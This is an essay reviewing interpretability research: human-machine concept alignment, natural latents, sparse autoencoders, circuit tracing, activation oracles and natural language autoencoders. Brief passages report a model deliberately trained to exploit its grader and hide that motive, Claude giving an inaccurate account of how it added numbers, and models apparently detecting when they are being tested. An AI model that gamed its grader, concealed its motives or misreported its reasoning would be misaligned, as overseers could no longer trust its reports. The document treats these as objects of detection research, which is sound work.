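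AlphaZero is a useful case because it never saw a human game. A network trained on human labels or human text may encode human concepts simply because it copied them. AlphaZero must have developed its versions of human chess concepts from the rules and the pressure to win, which suggests that some of these concepts reflect the game as well as the people who play it. The study is weak evidence about language models, because their training text is full of human concepts. A match between their representations and human concepts could come from the world, the text or both, and results from a game with fixed rules and a clear winner don't help determine which.

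### Finding the odd one out

A probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. In the odd-one-out task, people and networks receive the same three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

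To analyse the choices, researchers describe each object by a list of numbers, one per property and none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The most similar pair belongs together, and the remaining object is the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) explains the task with a suit, a flamingo and a car. Suppose the car is pink, and that a person and a network weigh three properties as follows (the numbers are invented):

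| Object | Person: man-made, animal, pink | Network: man-made, animal, pink |
|---|---|---|
| Suit | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Flamingo | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Car | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

For the person, the suit and the car have a similarity of 2 × 2 = 4, the flamingo and the car 1 × 1 = 1, and the suit and the flamingo 0, so the flamingo is the odd one out. For the network, the suit and the car score 1 and the flamingo and the car score 4, so the suit is the odd one out. If the car were grey, both would pick the flamingo, and we couldn't tell from their answers that they weigh colour differently.

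In a real study, researchers observe only the choices. A program searches for the lists of numbers that best predict those choices, and people then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. The main human data set contains 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 online workers about photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. That is about 0.44 per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

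In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same triplets of objects to GPT-3.5, as names and descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, as photographs. They summarised each model's choices in 66 dimensions, the number already used for people. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This is a lenient standard, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variance.

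People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, but only people had dimensions for red and black. The models also made some finer distinctions than people did. GPT-3.5, for example, had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. People seem to rely on broader groups in this task, even though they can tell a cow from a lion.

A model that only reads would understandably miss colours. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reported a similar gap for about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. The models' representations resembled people's for features that have little to do with the senses or movement, but not for features that depend on them.

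A model's answers can look more human than its internal representations. Du and colleagues inferred the dimensions of GPT-3.5's and Gemini's representations from the models' answers, because the companies do not give outsiders access to the activations. For two open models, they could compare answers with activations. In Qwen2-VL, which takes pictures and text, similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.70 when computed from the model's answers, but only at 0.42 when computed from the activations of its image-processing part. For the text model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

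### Agreement for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) studied VGG-16, an older network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They took the activations from its second-to-last layer for 24,102 pictures of the same 1,854 objects and used them to compute 20 million odd-one-out choices. Fitting the network's choices produced 70 dimensions, and fitting people's choices produced 68. Overall, the similarities between objects for the network and for people correlated at 0.55.

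The researchers found that people relied mostly on what things are, while the network relied much more on what they look like. Combined with Du and colleagues' results, this places people between a network that learned from pictures, which relies on appearance more than people do, and a model that learned from text, which relies more on meaning.

Even dimensions with the same name differed between people and the network. The network had one that people would call "animal", but it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for cages and wire mesh, apparently because the network had picked up things that often appear in photographs with animals. Mahner and colleagues had already examined the network's dimensions with three standard tools. They made heat maps of the parts of a picture that mattered to a dimension, generated new pictures that scored as high as possible on it, and altered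 colours, shapes and backgrounds. All three seemed to confirm the names. They found the mismatch only when they looked for pictures on which people and the network disagreed. They also found many triplets where people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions, as with the grey car.

People also sort objects at several levels, from breeds of dog up to living and non-living things. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements for three kinds of object triplet. When all three objects came from broadly different categories, image networks agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and people agreed with one another 62 per cent of the time. When the triplets tested the boundary of a single category, some networks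 agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. One network placed lizards close to plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which also handle language, did about as well as the better image networks or slightly better.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then adjusted one image network to imitate human judgements, used it to label a much larger set of triplets, and retrained the other networks on those labels. Agreement on the coarse triplets rose to between 66 and 69 per cent, and the networks now represented lizards as more similar to other animals. A network can score above the human figure because the researchers compared it with the majority choice, which varies less than any one person's choices. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the retrained networks were also better than the originals at learning a new category from one labelled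 picture. The original networks had been missing human distinctions that would have helped them, so the mismatch was not a sign that they had found a better way to categorise things.

The models in all these comparisons are several generations old, so the figures may well differ for current models. The warning about names applies to any model, because it concerns how people check whether a representation matches a human concept.

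### Whether capable networks converge

Separately trained networks often learn similar representations. To explain this, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models approach a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. They called this the *platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. Their evidence was that similarity scores between networks tend to rise with capability, even when one network processes images and the other processes text.

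Some of these scores compare networks as a whole. Researchers give two networks the same items, measure how similarly each network represents every pair, and compare the two sets of similarities. Other scores compare only each item's nearest neighbours. If one network's three nearest items to a lizard are a gecko, a snake and a frog, and another's are a gecko, a frog and a fern, the networks share two neighbours out of three.

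Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores can rise just because the networks get bigger. For example, if a layer has far more units than there are test items, and its activations are random, all the items end up about equally far apart. Two such layers produce nearly identical grids of similarities even though they have nothing in common.

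To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, so that its lizard might be paired with the other network's teapot, and recomputed the score many times. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded the shuffled scores as evidence of agreement. After this correction, the convergence in whole-network scores largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, including between images and text, but not in how far away those neighbours were. The researchers proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are close to which.

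*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) pointed out that this contrast was hard to interpret, because the surviving scores were local and measured relations, while the others were global and measured distances. The paper varied scale and type of measure separately, and concluded that networks share relations between items more than exact distances.

Convergence between networks would not by itself make them understandable. Two networks might both encode a distinction that no person draws, or both fail to separate animals from cages because they learned from similar photographs. But if networks and people treat the same items as similar, someone who wants to know what an unfamiliar activation stands for can at least start by looking at the items closest to it.

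### When one mind's variables can be expressed in another's

The comparisons so far measure how well particular networks match. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked what would guarantee a match. Locatello and colleagues had shown that data alone cannot single out one set of internal variables, so two minds that predict the same things may represent them differently. Wentworth and Lorell looked for variables that would still match despite this.

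They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains what they see with a *latent* (Λ), a variable that neither observes directly. The agents assign the same probabilities to the observations, though their latents may differ. Two conditions determine whether Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew Bob's value could work out hers.

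*Mediation* means that the latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Once someone knows its value, X₁ provides no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that each observation on its own is enough to determine the latent. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In practice, one observation determines Λ only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the average uncertainty about Λ that remains, H(Λ | Xᵢ), in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of molecules in one region gives no further information about their motion in a distant one.

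The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so that it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Alice's latent is then independent of itself, which is possible only if it doesn't vary. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be determined by Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob can use X₁ itself, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is fixed. The guarantee covers this case, so X₁ alone must determine Alice's latent. The same argument applies to X₂, which gives redundancy.

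### Two batches of coin flips

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability, called its bias. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂.

The bias is only approximately a natural latent. It satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known, but it satisfies redundancy only roughly. If the first batch has 620 heads and the second 609, the estimates are 0.620 and 0.609, each with a standard error of about 0.015. Both batches place the bias near 0.6, but neither determines its third decimal. Rounding the bias would make the batches agree more often, but they would then be slightly dependent even when the rounded value is known.

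Wentworth and Lorell give figures for a simpler quantity, the median of a batch, which here records whether heads or tails came up more often. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities and are almost as likely to give a majority of heads as of tails.

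In the approximate version of the theorem, a latent with a mediation error of ε_med determines a redundant quantity to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Here the limit is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. It holds for the bias and any other latent that makes the two batches independent. For example, Bob might think in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a bias of 0.62 becomes 0.49. He has never used Alice's scale, but he can tell her which side will probably come up more often by checking whether his number is above zero.

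### What the theorem leaves out

Real people and machines may not meet the assumptions, including the requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. A machine is often valuable because it predicts something that people can't, and then the guarantee does not apply. It could still apply to other observations for which people and the machine make the same predictions.

They must also divide the world into the same two parts, and each latent must explain everything that connects those parts. Everyday concepts rarely explain that much. For example, knowing that two photographs both show an animal does not account for everything they have in common. Many situations have no natural latent, because no quantity satisfies both conditions even approximately.

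The guarantee also has a direction. If a human concept is a natural latent, a machine whose latents mediate must contain the information needed to compute it, which is encouraging for people who use probes. For people to be able to express a machine's variable, that variable must be the natural latent, and their own concepts must mediate. The theorem proves that a function from one latent to the other exists, but the function could be far too complicated for a person to find or use. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the agents would still have to do the hard work of matching words to latents.

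### Distinctions that may have no human concept

Every method described above starts from human concepts, groupings or predictions. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models also use "xeno-representations", distinctions that have no adequate human counterpart.

Researchers could locate a xeno-representation in a network, record when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, and still have no concept for what it represents. Artiles and colleagues describe a milder possibility, in which a machine may produce ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. Scientists can state, test and build on such ideas.

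One argument that learned representations may not match human concepts relies on counting. Any way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups is a possible distinction. Ten units that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, which can be divided in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could write useful descriptions of more than a tiny fraction of these. If activations could take infinitely many values, some distinctions would have no finite description.

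This shows that many distinctions alien to humans are possible, but not that any network uses one. Almost all of those divisions are arbitrary lists of states, and nothing in training favors them. Pierucci and colleagues make the same point, and count something as a representation only if it is stable and plays a part in the model's computation. By the same arithmetic, most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, and mathematicians can work without them.

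Pierucci and colleagues also argue that finding familiar concepts inside models, such as sentiment, places and refusals, is weak evidence against alien ones. They compare the question to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen extraterrestrials, and argue that interpretability researchers have mostly looked for concepts they already knew. A probe needs a labelled concept, and even methods that begin without labels are usually judged by the features that people can name. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the AlphaZero probes. It weakens the case against xeno-representations but is not evidence for them.

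The paper proposes a way to find direct evidence of representations beyond human reach, but presents none itself. A candidate representation should appear reliably in a defined set of contexts, altering it should consistently change what the model does, and attempts to say what it means should give weak or unstable answers. The paper's illustrations, such as a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program, are hypothetical. Its closest real examples are networks that map smells or touch. One odour map preserves the relationships that people perceive between smells and also predicts the responses of distantly related animals. It is a poor example of something beyond human reach because people can perceive smells, even though they have few words for them.

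The third criterion has a further weakness. Repeated failures to explain a concept don't show whether people can't understand it or just haven't found it yet. The circles in Nanda and colleagues' addition network would have met all three criteria for a researcher who had never learned about sines and cosines. The lack of a name is even weaker evidence that people can't understand a concept. Du and colleagues judged 6 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 9 of Gemini's too hard to explain with a single label, but they judged the same of 4 of the 66 that came from people.

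A better test would be to train people on examples of a concept that may be beyond human understanding and see whether they can classify new examples. Success would show that people can learn the concept. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports an attempt to show this by giving four leading grandmasters positions that illustrate concepts from AlphaZero not found in human games. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the teaching might have been bad. It would be stronger evidence that people can't learn the concept if other networks learned it easily from the same examples while people kept failing after being taught in many different ways.

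## Translating a network's internal representations for people

Before people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a network, someone has to find it among the activations and describe it. Since probes only test for concepts people have already named, researchers have developed other methods that start from the activations.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A short list of active features, which still need labels |
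| Circuit tracing | One prompt and its answer | A diagram of the features that led to the answer |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in words | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A description in words |

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after converting it into an internal code. For a *sparse* autoencoder, the input is an activation from the network researchers want to study. The code has many more entries than the activation, but only a few are nonzero for any one input. Researchers hope this will undo superposition and give each feature its own entry.

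The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values f, and the decoder turns f back into an estimate of h:

f = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of numbers. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each stretched by the value of its feature. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

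L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers keep every direction at length 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by pairing tiny feature values with very long directions.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first direction plus four times the second gives exactly (3, 4), and so does five times the third. The penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients. With λ = 0.2, it is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 for the pair and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. The penalty also distorts the reconstruction slightly. If the third direction's coefficient drops from 5 to 4.9, the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.98, for a total of 0.99, compared with 1 for the exact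 reconstruction.

Neither term in the loss depends on whether people can understand the features. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that unreadable directions would satisfy the loss just as well. Any meaning has to come later, when someone labels the features.

### From a feature to a label

The features of a trained autoencoder are numbered but have no names. To label feature 4,017, say, researchers run the network on a large collection of text, record the feature's value at every word and select the passages where it is highest. These passages might all come from companies' letters to customers, with phrases like "we are sorry, but we cannot refund your ticket". A person reading them might propose the label "apologies".

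Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models now do most of the labelling. Researchers at OpenAI first automated it in 2023, for single units of the older model GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open pipeline that writes and scores labels for sparse autoencoder features.

The usual score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity. A second language model receives only the label and some new text, and estimates how active the feature is at each word. If the real values for five words are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0, and the estimates are 0, 0, 9, 1 and 0, the correlation is 0.99, an excellent score.

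A wrong label can score well too. Suppose feature 4,017 tracks refusals but is labelled "apologies". Among 100 new letters, 45 refuse something and apologise, 45 do neither, 5 only refuse and 5 only apologise. The label correctly predicts whether the feature is active in 90 of the 100 letters. It would fail badly on court rulings, because judges often refuse requests and rarely apologise. According to Šekrst and Geld, the OpenAI researchers acknowledged that a high score doesn't show whether a label captures what a feature does or something correlated with it.

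EleutherAI, a research group, has worked on a stricter test. A language model uses the labels to estimate all the feature values, and researchers replace the real values in the network with these estimates. If the labels captured everything that mattered, the network would behave almost as before. Part of any change in behavior would come from the autoencoder, because its reconstruction is imperfect even with the real values.

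### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could help with a task people already cared about, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open language models. Some of the harmful requests used role-play that tricks models into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

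The researchers compared an ordinary linear probe on the activations with probes restricted to the autoencoder's features, and tested them all on disguises that had not appeared in training. The feature-based probes should have had an advantage, because a probe that relied on a real feature for harmful intent would be less likely to pick up on incidental wording.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. No single feature could separate even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when given the reconstruction ĥ instead of h, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to the task.

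Smith and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma has no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe succeeded by combining many smaller concepts, or has one that the autoencoder missed. They moved most of their effort to other methods, but they did find the autoencoder's features useful for checking data. Using them, they discovered that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in trivial formatting, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have used as a shortcut.

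The team also warned about averaging label scores. Suppose 900 rarely active features have labels that score 0.9, and 100 very common ones have labels that score 0.3. The average is 0.84, but if the common features account for 90 per cent of all activity, the average weighted by activity is 0.36. Someone reading the labels for an ordinary sentence would then mostly see poor ones.

### Later tests of sparse autoencoders

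Nobody knows all the true features of a real language model, so nobody can count how many an autoencoder has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* avoided this problem by building artificial data from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. This can happen because different sets of directions can add up to the same activation, such as (3, 4), so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't reveal which set produced it.

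*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that more accurate reconstructions of a network's activations did not necessarily preserve its written output better.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are weak tools for acting on known concepts but powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. This would explain why they did worse than a probe in Google DeepMind's tests. The probe learned from thousands of requests already labeled as harmful or harmless, and people can't label examples of a concept they don't have. The argument makes sparse autoencoders more relevant to unfamiliar representations than their record on practical tasks suggests, but it gives no more reason to think that the network uses the features they find.

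### Circuit tracing

A list of active features shows what a network encodes at one point, but not how it gets from the question to the answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to work out those steps. They first train a replacement model that imitates the original and is built from sparse features they can inspect. Then, for a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

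Anthropic's researchers used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a two-step question, asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The intervention was necessary because the graph describes the replacement, not the original model. A replacement can match the original's outputs without sharing its inner workings, as the two skull-drawing networks did. But "Sacramento" came from the original model, and a badly misleading replacement would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. Šekrst and Geld therefore treat the intervention as the best test available, though an imperfect one, since the manipulated features still belong to the replacement. The test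 also takes a great deal of human effort for every prompt. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a news summary of the research, notes that the methods capture only part of the model's computation.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In the same research, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers without writing out any steps. The graph contained two parallel paths. Features on one path responded to rough sizes, such as "about 36" and "about 60", and led to an estimate of about 92. Features on the other path responded only to the last digits, 6 and 9, whose sum ends in 5.

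The first path gives an estimate of 92, and the second gives a last digit of 5. Both are needed to determine the answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The first path doesn't need to be precise, because any estimate from 91 to 99 would lead to the same answer.

Children learn a different method at school. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the one, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described this method, including carrying the one. The graph showed no carrying step. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them.

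The model's account explains well why 36 + 59 = 95, and a child could learn to add from it, but it is wrong about how the model reached the answer. A correct answer accompanied by sound reasoning is therefore no evidence that the reasoning produced the answer.

People make similar mistakes. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and were then secretly handed the photograph they had rejected. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers could detect the error because they had a record of the original choice, much as Anthropic had the graph. The psychologists did not dismiss all such reports, and in later work people's reports drew partly on real evidence about their decision. Misleading feedback influenced them more when that evidence was weak.

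Models can also learn to predict their own behaviour better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change their behaviour, and checked the predictions by making the change. Their predictions also improved for prompts from sources not in the training data. Training the models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour had mixed results.

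Other models add in ways that partly resemble Claude's. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix, and proposed that the models add by the Clock method. Researchers first described this method in small networks and later revised that description. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced a module that computes several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, the module computes the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Claude's second path also computes the remainder after division by 10, which is the sum's last digit.

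### Activation oracles

Attribution graphs take an expert a long time to read. An activation oracle instead lets someone ask in plain English what a set of activations encodes. The idea comes from *LatentQA*, which trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) extended it to a much wider range of questions.

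The oracle is a copy of the model under study that receives extra training. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols. At an early layer, researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The second term has the direction of v and the length of h, so activations of any size have a comparable effect. The oracle then answers the question in words.

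It learned from about a million examples whose correct answers came from the text. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it had to reproduce the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

In these tests, the oracles had to report information that appeared nowhere in the text. In one, researchers had trained 20 models to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Asked about details such as that person's favourite food or sport, oracles for open models were right about 14 per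 cent of the time, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35 per cent of the time. The oracles therefore extracted some real information, but most of their answers were wrong. They had not been trained to express doubt, so they often answered even when their confidence was low.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on the step-by-step reasoning of Qwen3, an open language model. About half of the answers were too vague to be wrong, like one that described the model as "uncertain about its calculations". Others were specific but absurd. While Qwen3 worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that Qwen3 was unsure how many fish were in a pond.

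Even when the oracle answers correctly, its answer may not come from the model's internal state. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, and the oracle's training makes it good at recovering those words, so it may be doing only what a person could do by reading the text. To test this, Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and made the model's reasoning contain exactly the same words at the point they tested. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact.

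Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded with better training in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Their most effective single change was a new set of training questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the preceding words alone. Together, their changes raised the score on their own benchmark, where guessing scores zero, from 0.244 to 0.435. They also found that some apparent failures came from a bias towards answering "no". On one set of yes-or-no questions, an oracle was right only half the time, but 83 per cent of the time it gave "yes" a higher probability for a question whose correct answer was yes than for one whose correct answer was no.

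Even the improved oracles often make things up, but asking repeatedly helps to catch this. On the secret-word test, 46.6 per cent of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they know the answers to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need those answers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short description z. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces an estimate ĥ. The researchers train both copies together to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². The system works like a sparse autoencoder,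 except that its internal code is English text.

This loss does not require the English to make sense. In early experiments, some systems produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written, and added a penalty for departing too far from that style. The finished systems captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

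In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote any more, a description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

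An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it. This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the program that graded it and to hide this. An automated investigator with access to descriptions of the model's internal representations uncovered the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

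### Descriptions that are useful and mostly false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked descriptions from four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text did not support, or contradicted, more than three quarters of each system's claims. Even so, another language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of questions about the text, such as what its topic was or whether it mentioned a certain name.

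Both results are possible because the descriptions tend to be right about the general subject and wrong about the details. In one source text, "Jonn Hart" was the stage name of a person really called Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was about to give someone's real name, but it contained three invented names, including "Kristopher Ellis".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about equally common throughout training, but when Lek and colleagues trained three systems of their own, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A false detail on the right subject can still lead the reconstructor close to the right activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the descriptions for themes, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words.

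A reader can catch an invented name in a description by checking the text, but claims about what the model is doing are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that says, roughly, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, in which case the score would change little if the second were missing or falsely mentioned the reader's social class. Reconstruction therefore tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. In an early experiment by Chalnev, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but ordinary probes were better at classifying the same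 activations.

A good explanation should help people predict what a model will do when something changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether the methods do this, using odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for the values returned by a function in a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, answering 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

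A language model then had to predict whether such changes would alter the behaviour, either from the original conversation alone or with one of the tools. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the researchers had changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the behaviour.

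This result is stronger evidence against the tools than their success in finding planted secrets is for them, because nobody had trained these models to behave this way. But the tools were only allowed to read activations, because a tool that altered them could have come close to running the experiment itself. This limits the result, since the Dallas test and the rhyme test both relied on altering activations.

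### Features of a protein model

The networks in these studies mostly process human language, so many of their features are likely to have names already. Protein models are a better place to look for unnamed features. They learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, ESM-2, and compared where each feature was active with biologists' notes in protein databases.

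Up to 2,548 of the autoencoder's features in a layer matched a known biological concept, such as a site where a protein binds another molecule, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of ESM-2's individual units in a layer matched a concept, and they covered no more than 15. The autoencoder therefore made much more of ESM-2's content understandable to biologists.

Some mismatches were gaps in the database. One feature was active on the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was also strongly active in a protein whose entry did not mention the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the pattern was there. The feature led researchers to a fact missing from the first database, whereas a match would only have shown that the model had learned something biologists knew. Researchers could verify this fact without knowing how ESM-2 had found it.

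Other features were active on consistent patterns that matched no note. Simon and Zou had a language model describe some of these features and then use its descriptions to predict their activity in other proteins. A successful prediction shows that the description fits the pattern, but a biologist can't learn from it whether the pattern does anything in a living cell or what it does.

### New concepts in old words

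The main objection to translating representations into words is that people and language models have to label features with existing words. If a feature tracks something new, the label will name the closest familiar thing and may leave out exactly what is new. A label that predicts most of the feature's activity can make this worse, because people are likely to dismiss the rest as noise.

Defenders of labelling can reply that labels are testable. A label implies where a feature will be active and what will happen if someone changes the feature, so a label that misses something important should eventually lead to a wrong prediction. The label "apologies" predicts the feature's activity well in customers' letters but would fail on court rulings. Such failures would also show researchers where to look for a better description.

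The reply works only if someone tests cases where the feature's activity doesn't match its label, and those cases are hardest to think of when the concept is unfamiliar. Interventions have a similar weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude's activations suggested the model suspected it was being tested, and that such descriptions became less common when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that the same would happen if the activations encoded only how artificial a prompt was. The intervention confirms that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that "suspicion" is the right word for how it does this.

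Intervening on different directions in a network may produce a similar change in behaviour. When Braun derived steering directions for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt, the directions differed but worked about equally well. On some examples, steering had the opposite of the intended effect. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a direction affects the behaviour, but much weaker evidence that its label describes what it represents.

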